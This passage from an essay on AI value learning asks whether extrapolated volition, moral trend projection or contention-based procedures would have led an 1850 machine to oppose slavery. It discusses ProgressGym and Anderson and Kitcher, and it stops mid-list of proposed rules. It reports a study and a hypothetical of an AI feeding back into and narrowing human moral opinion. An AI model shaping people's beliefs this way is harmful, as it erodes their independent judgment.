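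Yudkowsky partly answers this with another example, in which Fred wants to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred hates Steve and made up the explanation afterward. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. For this reason, Arbital makes self-knowledge one of the main directions of extrapolation.

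The AI could treat a planter in the same way. Suppose he says he keeps slaves for their own good, but his real motive is money, and he believes greed cannot justify owning anyone. The AI would then try to predict what he would want without the greed.

Many white Americans had no money in slavery, and their views suggest roughly what planters would have thought without a financial motive. Most white Kentuckians owned no slaves, yet they helped defeat even a very gradual emancipation plan in 1849. So without greed, a planter might have thought somewhat like an average Ohioan, who would have condemned slavery but might well have opposed abolition.

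The AI would need to remove racial prejudice as well, but Yudkowsky's method removes only motives that the person would disown. Most white Americans already considered greed a sin. Far fewer considered their feelings about race a fault, though some might have after learning more about where those feelings came from.

### Being better people and growing up together

Some slaveholders left evidence in their wills of the people they wished they were. The Virginia congressman John Randolph, who died in 1833, left instructions to free his slaves and wrote that he regretted ever having owned one. After a long court fight, nearly 400 of the people he had enslaved left for Ohio in 1846 to settle on land his estate had bought for them, but white residents drove them away.

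Few owners followed Randolph's example. The census of 1850 counted 1,467 people freed in the previous year, or about one in every 2,200 enslaved people. Some states made it difficult to free anyone, so this figure understates how many owners wished to do so. But many owners wanted to remain masters and to be kind, Christian ones. If an AI had made them more like the people they wished to be, they might have continued to own people but stopped selling children away from their mothers and taught those they enslaved to read the Bible.

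Yudkowsky includes the last condition, growing up farther together, because people change one another's minds. The AI predicts how people would develop through long contact and argument, rather than alone, and it may leave out influences that people would not want to count.

White Americans in the North and South had been growing apart. The Methodists split over slavery in 1844 and the Baptists in 1845, and members of the new southern churches then discussed slavery mostly among themselves. The predicted conversation would have to include white people who had stopped talking to each other, as well as Black Americans, whom many white people had never listened to. If Black Americans took part on equal terms, this condition might do more for abolition than the other three. A white Southerner who had spent years arguing with Douglass as an equal would find it hard to go on believing that Douglass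 should be someone's property. But if the AI based its prediction on how Americans behaved in 1850, it would predict that few white Southerners would agree to equal terms.

### Whose wishes, and what if they disagree?

If the AI had extrapolated only from the views of voters, nearly all of them white men, it would probably have concluded that slavery was wrong but not that it should be abolished. Including all free people would have added women, who had signed many of the antislavery petitions, and more than 400,000 free Black Americans. Including everyone would also have added the 3.2 million enslaved people, who had the clearest reason to want slavery ended.

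Arbital's article proposes to include everyone alive. It argues that ignoring living people who have no power is especially unpleasant, and that "everyone" is a simple line for people to agree on. A commenter objects that a rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and that equal weights would take the most from the investors and officials who are best able to stop the project. The planters would have made that argument in 1850. Their power might have forced an AI's builder to give in to them, but it would have been no reason to think that their wishes mattered more.

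Even with everyone included, the wishes might not agree. Yudkowsky says that coherence, the amount of agreement among the extrapolated wishes, is not a majority vote. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. This helps the enslaved, who were 13.8 percent of the population and whose wish for freedom was very strong and clear. The 1.7 million free people in slaveholding households were about 7 percent. If the other white objections to abolition weakened under reflection, the enslaved could have outweighed the opposition that remained.

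Yudkowsky also expects the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. An abolitionist would describe ending slavery as stopping people from doing something terrible, while a planter would describe it as imposing a new society on the South. The rule therefore favors whichever side gets to describe its position as preventing something. Yudkowsky had doubts about building such rules into the first version of the system, because they could make it too hard to move away from the programmers' choices.

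He also hopes that kindness will add up while hatred cancels out. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But white Americans far outnumbered Black Americans in 1850, and most of the hostility came from them, so it would not have canceled out.

If the wishes still disagree, the AI may extrapolate somewhat further or try a second order of evaluation, and then it should give up. If people's wishes could settle in several different places, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep acceptable options open instead of choosing among them. In Arbital's example, people may never agree on pizza toppings, but the AI can still protect them from being killed.

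Waiting would have closed off options for the enslaved, because a woman of fifty might die before anyone decided, and nobody could give back a life spent in slavery. If the AI freed people while it waited, the country could still reverse the decision later, as France did when Napoleon restored slavery in its colonies, and could compensate owners at any time. An AI that took the advice about keeping options open seriously would therefore have had a strong reason to begin with emancipation, although Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion.

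The worst case is that most people agree in wanting slavery. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent, and he refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent it. He thinks programmers who added one would be taking over the world and would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

Arbital's later version gives this problem a more elaborate answer, using the example of a majority that would happily own artificial people as slaves:

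1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, and lets them accept or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's reasoning that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had the power to.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they still object, the AI shuts down.

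Usually nobody can know what a person would do with unchecked power. But slaveholders had something close to it, so their behavior was on record in 1850, and the third step would have excluded much of the reasoning behind slavery. The AI would have reached that step only if the contributors had rejected the first result. Contributors in Boston might have rejected it, but those in Charleston would probably have accepted it.

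Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard is what people would want. They would set a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no one's wishes, however idealized, could change. But none of these four requirements forbids slavery, so the builder would have had to add a rule against it.

### Choosing what counts as improvement

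The most serious objection to idealized reflection may be that the designer decides what "better informed" and "wiser" mean. A southern minister could have defined a wiser person as one who knew the Bible better, and an economist as one who understood the cotton trade. Either could then have described that person's conclusions as what Americans really wanted.

Slaveholders already did something like this when they claimed to know what enslaved people wanted better than those people did, and treated their objections as ignorance. Yudkowsky warns that ordinary people should not claim to act for a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He trusts a well-built AI to do better, but someone would still have to define "better" for it.

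One alternative is to look for the standard in human nature. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent forum post, doubts that anyone can know whether CEV settles on a single answer. It proposes that AI learn the values humans evolved to have, including fairness among members of a society. A commenter replied that humans also evolved to like rank and dominance, and that concern for everybody came late. In 1850 this approach would also have left open who counted as a member of society. In 1776, Virginia's delegates had used almost the same words to exclude slaves.

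*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, proposes working with many people and systems that pursue different goals, without assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. This is more realistic about disagreement, but the planters' goals in 1850 included owning other people, so someone would still have had to decide which goals to support.

Yudkowsky's reply is to improve people in stages. The AI first works out what people would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then extrapolates toward that. Nearly everybody already wants the first improvements, since hardly anyone looking for a diamond wants to be wrong about which box it is in. If the people at each stage would approve the next one, the designer has less room to slip in a favorite conclusion.

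A moderate Kentuckian might have accepted such a series. He could start with court records and owners' advertisements, go on to the fugitives' narratives, and finally talk to the people who wrote them. A planter would be what Yudkowsky calls muddled if he refused to read any of it, or even to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, yet would be dismayed to learn that he was wrong. Muddled opposition counts for less, but the opposition of a planter who read everything, understood it and still wanted to keep his slaves would count in full.

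## Projecting the direction of moral change

In trend projection, the AI measures moral opinion at several past dates, forecasts what it will be at a later one, and acts on the forecast. The method relies on opinion changing between generations. A planter who has read everything may still want to keep his slaves, but he will die, and his grandchildren may think differently.

Later events will show whether a forecast of moral opinion was right. Acting on the forecast also requires the premise that later opinion is better, and the forecast's accuracy does not support that premise. In 1820 many leading Virginians called slavery an evil they had inherited, but by 1850 southern writers commonly called it a good. A machine built in Virginia in 1820 that perfectly predicted southern opinion thirty years ahead, and adopted it, would have become more favorable to slavery.

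The builder also has to choose how far ahead to project a trend. By most estimates, Americans drank less than half as much alcohol per head in 1845 as in 1830, and in 1851 Maine banned the sale of liquor. A prediction of national prohibition based on this trend would have been right for 1920 to 1933 but wrong for the years since.

### Forecasting from election returns

The most obvious numbers to project are the antislavery parties' shares of the national presidential vote.

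| Election | Party | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty | 0.3% |
| 1844 | Liberty | 2.3% |
| 1848 | Free Soil | 10.1% |
| 1852 | Free Soil | 4.9% |
| 1856 | Republican | 33.1% |

A builder in 1850 would have had only the first three. A straight line through the last two of those gives a forecast for 1852 of

$$2(10.1) - 2.3 = 17.9$$

percent, and a parabola through all three gives

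$$3(10.1) - 3(2.3) + 0.3 = 23.7$$

percent. Opinion researchers often project the log odds, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, instead of the share $y$ itself, so that a forecast can never fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. If the log odds had kept growing at their average rate, the antislavery vote in 1852 would have been 41 percent.

| Method | Forecast for 1852 | Forecast for 1856, after the 1852 result |
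|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 17.9% | -0.3% |
| Parabola | 23.7% | -13.3% |
| Log odds | 41% | 12% |
| Actual result | 4.9% | 33.1% |

The forecasts from all three methods were far too high for 1852 and far too low for 1856. In 1848 the Free Soil candidate, former president Martin Van Buren, brought with him many New York Democrats who had quarreled with their party. Most of them had gone back by 1852. In 1854 Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery, the Whig party fell apart, and the new Republican party took in many northern Whig voters. A forecaster could not have learned any of this from the earlier returns.

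Even the Republicans, who won 33.1 percent in 1856, wanted only to keep slavery out of the territories and did not propose to end it in the states. The Liberty party had been closer to abolition, so part of the jump from its 2.3 percent in 1844 to the Free Soilers' 10.1 percent in 1848 came from asking voters for less. In 1848 some Liberty men refused to join the Free Soilers and instead ran Gerrit Smith, who got about 2,500 votes, or 0.1 percent. A forecaster who followed only the abolitionist tickets would have had 0.3, 2.3 and 0.1 percent, and a straight line through the last two gives less than zero for 1852.

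### Choosing a series

Election returns were only one of the records a forecaster could have used in 1850, and the others disagreed.

| Series | What it showed by 1850 |
|---|---|
| Abolition by the states | Every state north of Delaware and Maryland had ended slavery or begun to by 1804, but no other slave state had followed |
| Abolition abroad | Mexico in 1829, most British colonies under a law of 1833, French colonies in 1848 |
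| Number of people enslaved | 0.70 million in 1790, 2.49 million in 1840, 3.20 million in 1850 |
| Enslaved share of the population | 17.8% in 1790, 13.8% in 1850 |
| Cotton | The crop of 1849 was about a quarter larger than that of 1839 |
| Antislavery societies in the South | Just over a hundred in 1827, hardly any ten years later |

The number of people enslaved was much easier to forecast than the antislavery vote. A straight line through the counts for 1840 and 1850 gives 3.92 million for 1860, and the actual count that year was 3.95 million. So one of the best forecasts available in 1850 was that slavery would keep growing. Enslaved people were a shrinking share of the population, but at the average rate of decline from 1790 to 1850, that share would not have reached zero until around 2060.

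A builder could reasonably decide to project only opinions, since a growing cotton crop is not a moral judgment. This would exclude the figures on cotton and population, but it would leave both the rise of the antislavery vote in the North and the collapse of the antislavery societies in the South. Counting as many countries as possible would favor abolition, and someone who did not know the answer could defend that choice on the ground that one country's trend might be a local accident. But a builder in Charleston could object that the machine was supposed to learn from Americans. (The changing associations of the word "slavery" in old books would not settle the matter, because most of the measured change came after 1850.)

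### Nine centuries of text

*ProgressGym*, the 2024 paper that warned about value lock-in, was the first systematic attempt to build trend projection into AI training. Its researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two copies of Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's text, one copy for each of two model sizes. The resulting eighteen models stand in for the people of their centuries. A questionnaire reduces each model's moral outlook to nineteen numbers, so a program can calculate how similar any two outlooks are.

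The researchers set an AI three tasks:

- In the first, it sees each century's judgments in turn and has to match them.
- In the second, it sees the same judgments but has to match later centuries as well.
- In the third, its answers also influence the model that stands in for the people, so it can speed up their moral change or hold it back.

The simplest way to attempt these tasks is to train on the current century's judgments. The alternative is to train on a forecast. Each century's model chooses between two answers to every question, recorded as +1 or -1. If $y_n$ is the current century's choice, a straight line through the last two centuries gives a forecast for the next one of

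$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = 2y_n - y_{n-1}$$

The researchers also tried a parabola through the last three centuries, which they used to look two centuries ahead:

$$\hat{y}_{n+2} = 6y_n - 8y_{n-1} + 3y_{n-2}$$

The first of these methods fits a sloping line, as the proof and a footnote show, although one formula in the paper would make it flat. The sign of the forecast gives the predicted answer, and its size determines how many copies of that answer go into the training data, up to five.

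These rules would have done little to support abolition. Let -1 stand for the answer that slavery is permissible. The straight line can never reverse the current answer, because $2y_n$ always outweighs $y_{n-1}$, so if people in the latest century accepted slavery, the forecast is also that slavery is permissible. The line only gives triple weight to an answer that has just changed.

The parabola can reverse the current answer only if people gave the opposite answer in an earlier century. If people rejected slavery in the first of the three centuries and accepted it in the next two, the forecast is +5, a strong rejection. If they accepted it in the first and rejected it in the next two, the forecast is -5, a prediction that slavery will come back. A builder in 1850 would have done better to record the share of people who gave each answer, so that a growing minority could affect the forecast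 before it became a majority.

The second task is the most direct test of prediction. The table shows scores out of 45 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on the comparisons without first fitting a separate scoring function. In each century, the AI either continued from its previous version or started afresh.

| Training target | RLHF, continuing | RLHF, fresh start | DPO, continuing | DPO, fresh start |
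|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Parabolic forecast | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

The straight-line forecast never scored highest. With DPO, copying the present predicted the future slightly better than either forecast did. With RLHF and a fresh start, both forecasts did much better than copying the present, but the RLHF scores are erratic. Training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and the researchers scored those rounds as zero. They call all these results exploratory.

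They also question how well their models reflect the values of the past. On basic moral concerns such as harm and loyalty, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. The researchers suggest that these concerns may have been stable, but the similarity could also come from Llama 3, the starting point for every model, which had already been trained on modern text. (Vintage language models are meant to avoid this problem.) They add that extrapolation can strengthen moral ideas already in the text but has no obvious way to produce new ones.

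The scoring also assumes that later opinion is better. In the second task, an AI earns points for having moral views that resemble those of later centuries, whatever those views were. The researchers chose this deliberately to avoid deciding in advance which direction counts as progress, but it means the test cannot distinguish moral progress from moral change.

### Noise and feedback

Later researchers have mostly studied other problems with changing values. The 2026 survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* groups *ProgressGym* with methods that track how well an AI satisfies different parties over time and with simulations in which AI agents adapt their norms to one another. Two studies from 2025 are more relevant to whether a machine could rely on a trend.

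In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices several times over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average. *ProgressGym*'s straight-line rule would treat each of these changes as the start of a trend and give it triple weight.

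Some of these people may have changed their answers because they thought harder about the question, while others were probably tired. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to learn from changes due to thought and ignore those due to tiredness, but they point out that choices alone don't reveal why someone changed. It is also hard to tell why white Southerners had grown more favorable to slavery since 1820. They had heard new arguments, but cotton had also made slavery more profitable, and mobs and postmasters had kept abolitionist writing away from them.

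The machine could also distort the trend it was trying to measure. In Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a formal model shows how. One AI and $N-1$ people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. The people make their own observations and also consult the AI, which has learned from them. They treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated opinions. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group becomes confident of something false whenever

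$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With a hundred people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed among those using GPT-4 but widened among those using GPT-3.5. In both groups, the diversity of these ideas turned downward when a new version of the model replaced an old one. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and are not sure what caused the changes.

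An AI in the 1850s could have started a similar loop. Suppose that, because the antislavery vote halved in 1852, it forecast that antislavery politics would soon disappear and advised voters accordingly. The 1856 election results would then have reflected the AI's influence as well as the voters' opinions, and a low antislavery vote would have seemed to confirm the forecast.

### Why some opinions gain ground

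Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, point out that projecting a trend makes sense only if a constant force pushes opinion in one direction. Eriksson and Strimling (2015) had already proposed such a force in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*. Their moral argument theory assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only some people. Eriksson and Strimling call people who respond to both kinds of argument conservatives and the rest liberals.

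An opinion has an argument advantage if considerations of harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. Let $l$ and $c$ be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold that opinion, $m$ its share in the whole population, and $q$ the proportion of liberals. In each period a person has a chance $d$ of hearing someone else's argument and a chance $s$ of being open to it. If $a$ is the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1, the shares change by

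$$\Delta l = ds\,[(1-l)m - (1-a)\,l(1-m)]$$

$$\Delta c = ds\,q\,(l - c)$$

Suppose half of each group holds the opinion at the start. Liberals begin to move toward it because arguments against it persuade them less often than arguments for it. Conservatives don't move at first because arguments for and against it persuade them equally well. As more liberals adopt the opinion, conservatives hear it defended more often and start to adopt it too.

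To measure the advantage, researchers ask people which arguments support their own view of an issue and which ones their opponents would use. The two sides give nearly the same answers. Strimling and colleagues tested how well this measure, using data up to 2010, would have predicted American opinion on 63 moral issues in 2018. Its average squared error was 19.9, compared with 27.8 for projecting past trends and 44.9 for assuming no change. So trends in moral opinion can help predict later opinion, at least over eight years in a modern democracy. In a later test, all the methods did worst on a few subjects, including free speech for people who advocate a coup and the treatment of Black Americans. Sudden events had apparently moved opinion on both, as the Kansas-Nebraska Act did in 1854.

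*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. The argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the actual direction of change. The clearest failure was on whether immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Considerations of harm, fairness and liberty strongly favored equal rights, yet support fell. This exception is worrying for the 1850 case because slavery also raised the question of who belongs to the group that has rights.

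Nobody measured argument advantages in 1850, but abolition probably had one. Abolitionists talked about cruelty, stolen wages and freedom. Defenders of slavery relied heavily on the Bible, social order and the authority of masters, though they also warned that emancipation would cause violence and violate the rights of owners. The theory would therefore have predicted growing support for abolition, even without a past trend to project.

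The AI would not have predicted that most white Americans would soon support abolition. The fastest change in the 2025 study was in acceptance of homosexuality, whose log odds rose by about 0.65 per decade. If 10 percent of white Americans favored abolition in 1850, support growing at that rate would have reached a majority around 1884. At the rate for acceptance of abortion, 0.24 per decade, it would have taken until the early 1940s. At either rate, an AI that projected opinion only twenty years ahead would have concluded that slavery should continue.

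The process also depends on open argument. Strimling told the science magazine Nautilus that it "can't work unless people are actually discussing it". The main preregistered test in 2025 left out societies that severely restrict speech, although a second analysis included them. Much of the South in 1850 would probably have been left out of the main test. There is also some doubt about the theory's account of persuasion. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, found some support for it in an experiment with 375 people, but earlier experiments had given mixed results.

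If the theory is right, the opinion that gains ground is the one with more support from concerns that nearly everybody shares. That is a better reason to act on a forecast than the mere passage of time. But the builder would then not need the forecast, because the machine could weigh those concerns directly and conclude in 1850 that slavery should be abolished, without waiting for a majority that might arrive in 1884 or 1941.

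### Was abolition likely?

Historians disagree about whether any constant force was leading to abolition. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown denies that abolition was inevitable, though he does not call it unlikely. He thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, even with industrial machinery, and that other countries would not have ended it without Britain's example and power.

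Brown emphasizes that many people in the eighteenth century were horrified by what they learned of the slave trade but did nothing about it. He argues that the American Revolution turned this discomfort into a political issue, because Britons and Americans began blaming each other for slavery. The British campaign against the slave trade started in the late 1780s, when the trade was flourishing. A forecaster who had measured moral disapproval beforehand would have found plenty of it, but could not have told from it when people would act.

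Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, connected British abolition to the decline of the sugar colonies. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued that those colonies were still valuable and growing when Britain gave up the slave trade in 1807. His argument is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict abolition from trends in profits. But Drescher also stressed the huge popular petition campaigns behind abolition, which make it look less like the work of a few unusual people.

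In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used abolition as a leading example of how history could easily have gone another way. One objection is that opposition to slavery produced results in several places. Vermont, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts acted against slavery before the British campaign began, and in 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, started the revolt that ended slavery there. These cases make it hard to believe that everything depended on a few activists in London. But they don't show that slavery was bound to end in the American South, where no state had begun to abolish it by 1850. Delaware came closest in 1847, when a bill for gradual emancipation failed by one vote in its senate.

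The way slavery ended in the United States would also have been hard to forecast. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states. The Civil War began the next month, before enough states had ratified it. In 1865 the states ratified a different amendment, which abolished slavery everywhere in the country. A forecaster in 1850 would have had to anticipate secession, a long war and a Union victory.

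If abolition depended on events like these, a machine could not have inferred it from trends in the record of 1850 and could have predicted it only by luck. Even if a forecaster had known the exact probability of abolition, that probability would have been the wrong kind of reason to support it. Brown thinks the British movement would have developed differently if Thomas Clarkson, its most important organizer, had died of smallpox at six. Clarkson's death might have changed the odds that slavery would end by a given date, but it would not have made slavery any less wrong.

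## Rules for changing the system's mind

A forecaster in 1850 had to work from the existing record. If the system could seek out evidence instead, for example by questioning people who had escaped to Canada or requesting crop figures from Jamaica, its builder would have to decide in advance when new evidence should change its conclusions. Too loose a rule would let whoever printed the most pamphlets determine those conclusions, while too strict a rule would keep them the same as American opinion in 1850.

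The builder also has to choose the rule without knowing where it leads. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests how to do this. She judges a moral change by the process that produced it, so she doesn't have to assume her own opinions are right. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to call the change progress. They can learn by correcting for bias and by "experiments in living", in which they try a social arrangement and see how people fare under it.

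### How power biases moral reasoning

People with power can impose rules on others who can't easily refuse, and they easily mistake obedience for agreement. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson compares this to wishful thinking in medicine. Researchers run double-blind trials because their hopes can affect what they see. These trials don't guarantee a true result, but they make it more trustworthy, and she thinks moral inquiry needs its own corrections.

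One of Anderson's examples is Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem and opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated. He said the same about the rights of slaves, yet his plan would have kept most people born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. Anderson thinks only bias explains the difference.

She also uses the life of John Newton, an English slave trader who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and that he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He left the sea in 1754 but did not publish his attack on the trade until 1788. That delay is discouraging for any procedure that relies on private reflection.

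The correction Anderson proposes is contention, in which people at the bottom complain, petition, boycott and disobey until those at the top can no longer carry on as usual. She reads every act of resistance by an enslaved person as a declaration that they did not accept the system. Slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were better off than Northern workers. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to ask for masters. (A few free Black Southerners did ask for enslavement, usually because the law would otherwise have forced them to leave their families.) A machine could have compared movement in the two directions in 1850 without any view about whether slavery was wrong.

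Contention alone can't settle the matter, though. Anderson thinks moral principles are those everybody could agree to live by, so mass resistance to an arrangement is strong evidence against it. But slaveholders resisted abolition at least as hard as others resisted slavery, so the machine also needs a way to examine the reasons on each side.

### Three emancipations

*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the emancipations in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. In all three places, freed people fought with landowners and officials over what free labor would mean.

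| Place | What observers hoped or feared to learn | What many freed people did | Results available by 1850? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, from 1793 | Could plantations survive without slavery, and could former slaves govern? | Left the sugar estates for small farms | Yes |
| Jamaica, from 1834 | Would free workers grow sugar more cheaply than slaves? | Bargained over wages and rent, and bought land | Yes |
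| American South, from 1862 | Would freed people grow cotton for wages? | Refused gang labor and sought their own land | No |

In Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the officials who ended slavery required field workers to stay on the plantations for a share of the crop. Toussaint Louverture, the Black general who ruled the colony by 1800, put the workers under military discipline. Workers evaded these rules and later a rural code of 1826 with the same purpose. Sugar exports fell from about 141 million pounds in 1789 to about 33,000 pounds in 1826. Exports of coffee, which a family could grow on a small plot, fell only from 77 million pounds to 32 million.

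Defenders of slavery constantly cited the sugar figure, but a careful machine would also have considered the coffee figure and allowed for the effects of a long war and of Haiti's treatment abroad. Birrell (2022) points out in *Abolishing slavery was no cause for smugness* that Britain, France, Spain and the United States ostracized the new country. In 1825 France demanded a huge payment in return for recognition.

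British abolitionists had a more definite hypothesis. The historian Allen Guelzo, discussing Seymour Drescher's work, writes that they wanted West Indian emancipation to prove Adam Smith's claim that free labor is superior to slave labor. They went ahead even though the statistics favored slavery on sugar plantations and the early results from Haiti and Sierra Leone were discouraging.

Parliament delayed full freedom. According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, former field slaves were to work as "apprentices" without pay for forty and a half hours a week until 1840. That left them a little over thirty hours of labor a week to sell. Apprentices resisted, and in 1837 one of them, James Williams, published an account of floggings and punishment on a treadmill. The colonies ended the system in 1838, two years early for field workers.

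Jamaican planters then charged their former slaves rent for their houses and gardens, hoping to keep them in the cane fields. Thousands of families bought plots elsewhere, and many women gave up field work. Jamaica's sugar exports fell by about half. Exports rose slightly in Antigua and Barbados, which had little spare land. This suggests that freed people worked for the planters only when they had no better choice.

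Abolitionists had chosen to judge emancipation by sugar production, and by that measure Jamaica looked like a failure. In December 1849 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle mocked freed Jamaicans as idlers living on pumpkins, and *De Bow's Review* soon reprinted him. John Bigelow, a New York newspaper editor who visited the island in January 1850, blamed much of the same decline on the planters' mismanagement. Anderson argues that an experiment in living corrects bias better when everyone it affects helps to design and interpret it. The freed people would hardly have chosen sugar production as the measure of success.

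The evidence was much clearer on the prediction that emancipation would lead to a massacre. Britain freed about 800,000 people and no massacre followed. Three accounts on Bloomsbury's list of primary documents were in print by 1838, including Williams's and a report by James Thome and Horace Kimball, whom the American Anti-Slavery Society had sent to investigate. Thome and Kimball were not neutral, but they quoted planters whose survival anyone could check.

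Antigua's planters had skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once in 1834, also peacefully. Many white abolitionists thought freedom had to come slowly. In 1807 William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, called slaves "as yet incapable" of freedom, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*. If the system had compared Antigua with Jamaica, it would have had good evidence against his view.

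The American results came after 1850, too late for the AI to learn from them. In 1862, during the Civil War, Northern reformers brought wage labor to captured cotton plantations on the South Carolina coast. They found that many freed people preferred to grow food on their own land. Across the South, freed people's refusal to work in gangs helped bring about sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot for part of the crop. Sharecropping often left families in debt, but it gave them more control over their work than gang labor had. Anderson concludes that in all three places freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about themselves.

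### A conversation that includes everyone

Philip Kitcher (2022), in *Naturalising Kant*, tries to build a method from such episodes. His three model cases of moral progress are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. In each, people who suffered under the accepted morality complained, and others ignored them. He therefore argues that a society should start from complaints, rank them by urgency, find out which are warranted, and then look for a remedy.

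At every stage, he wants the discussion to meet three conditions:

- It includes representatives of every perspective among the people affected.
- It relies on well-supported information, and nobody treats a disputed premise as settled.
- The participants try to enter into one another's perspectives, and look for an outcome that all of them can tolerate.

The debate over slavery in 1850 failed on all three, and an observer could have seen this without knowing who was right. Congress had refused for years to discuss antislavery petitions. Calhoun had relied on the faulty insanity figures from the 1840 census. Few white Southerners had tried to see slavery from a slave's perspective. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that Kitcher believes progress in his model cases was needlessly slow and that his method could have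 made it faster.

If "an outcome that all can tolerate" gives each side a veto, however, slaveholders could have blocked abolition forever. Kitcher partly avoids this by treating the ideal as a tool for finding faults in existing debates. It can show that a defense of slavery came from a badly run discussion, but it can't by itself settle the question when a planter hears everyone out and still refuses to accept abolition.

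Oppressed people may also come to accept their position, and Kitcher wants the method to test for this "false consciousness". A builder should be wary of the idea, because anyone can use it to dismiss an unwelcome answer. Slaveholders dismissed complaints in much the same way, by blaming outside agitators. Kitcher's better suggestion is a voluntary trial in which people who want to drop a restriction do so. A planter who sincerely believed his slaves were content should have expected few to leave if he let them.

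### Did argument matter?

Many historians and philosophers doubt that conversation had much to do with abolition. Kellogg's (2022) review of Kitcher's book *Moral Progress* quotes a commentator who calls much moral progress "a history of power". The dominated eventually took some of that power for themselves.

In *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery ...?*, Nigel Pleasants (2018) makes a related objection. He thinks people before abolition had about the same moral capacities as people today, so better character cannot explain the change. Elsewhere he argues that people stayed complicit mainly because practical barriers kept them from seeing slavery as something they could do without. On this view, people needed workable alternatives to slavery before they could accept moral criticism of it.

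History gives him a good deal of support. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits both activists in Britain and resistance by the enslaved for the British acts of 1807 and 1833. In December 1831, a refusal to work without wages in Jamaica grew into a revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people, and Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years later. In Saint-Domingue, the French government ratified what a revolt had already achieved, and American slavery ended in a war.

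In the thought experiment, though, the machine only has to judge whether slavery should end, and it could conclude that it should without being able to end it. If Pleasants is right, it matters more whether people in 1850 could see alternatives to slavery, and they could see them in the free states and the West Indies. A machine built in 1700 would have had much less evidence of alternatives, so the same rules might have failed then.

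When the machine learns from history, it should not treat victory as proof that the winner was right. Napoleon's army restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, which showed only that the army was stronger. But a struggle can still produce evidence. Kellogg gives the example of American women who took jobs during the First World War, which undercut the claim that they were too fragile to vote. Similarly, a free village in Jamaica was evidence about what freed people could do, regardless of what had forced Parliament to abolish slavery.

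### Five rules

A builder could turn these arguments into instructions for a value learner:

1. Before judging a practice, question the people it burdens, and check what they report.
2. Where law or violence keeps people quiet, treat their silence as missing data, not as consent.
3. Disregard a reason if the people who benefit from it would reject the same reason when it counted against them.
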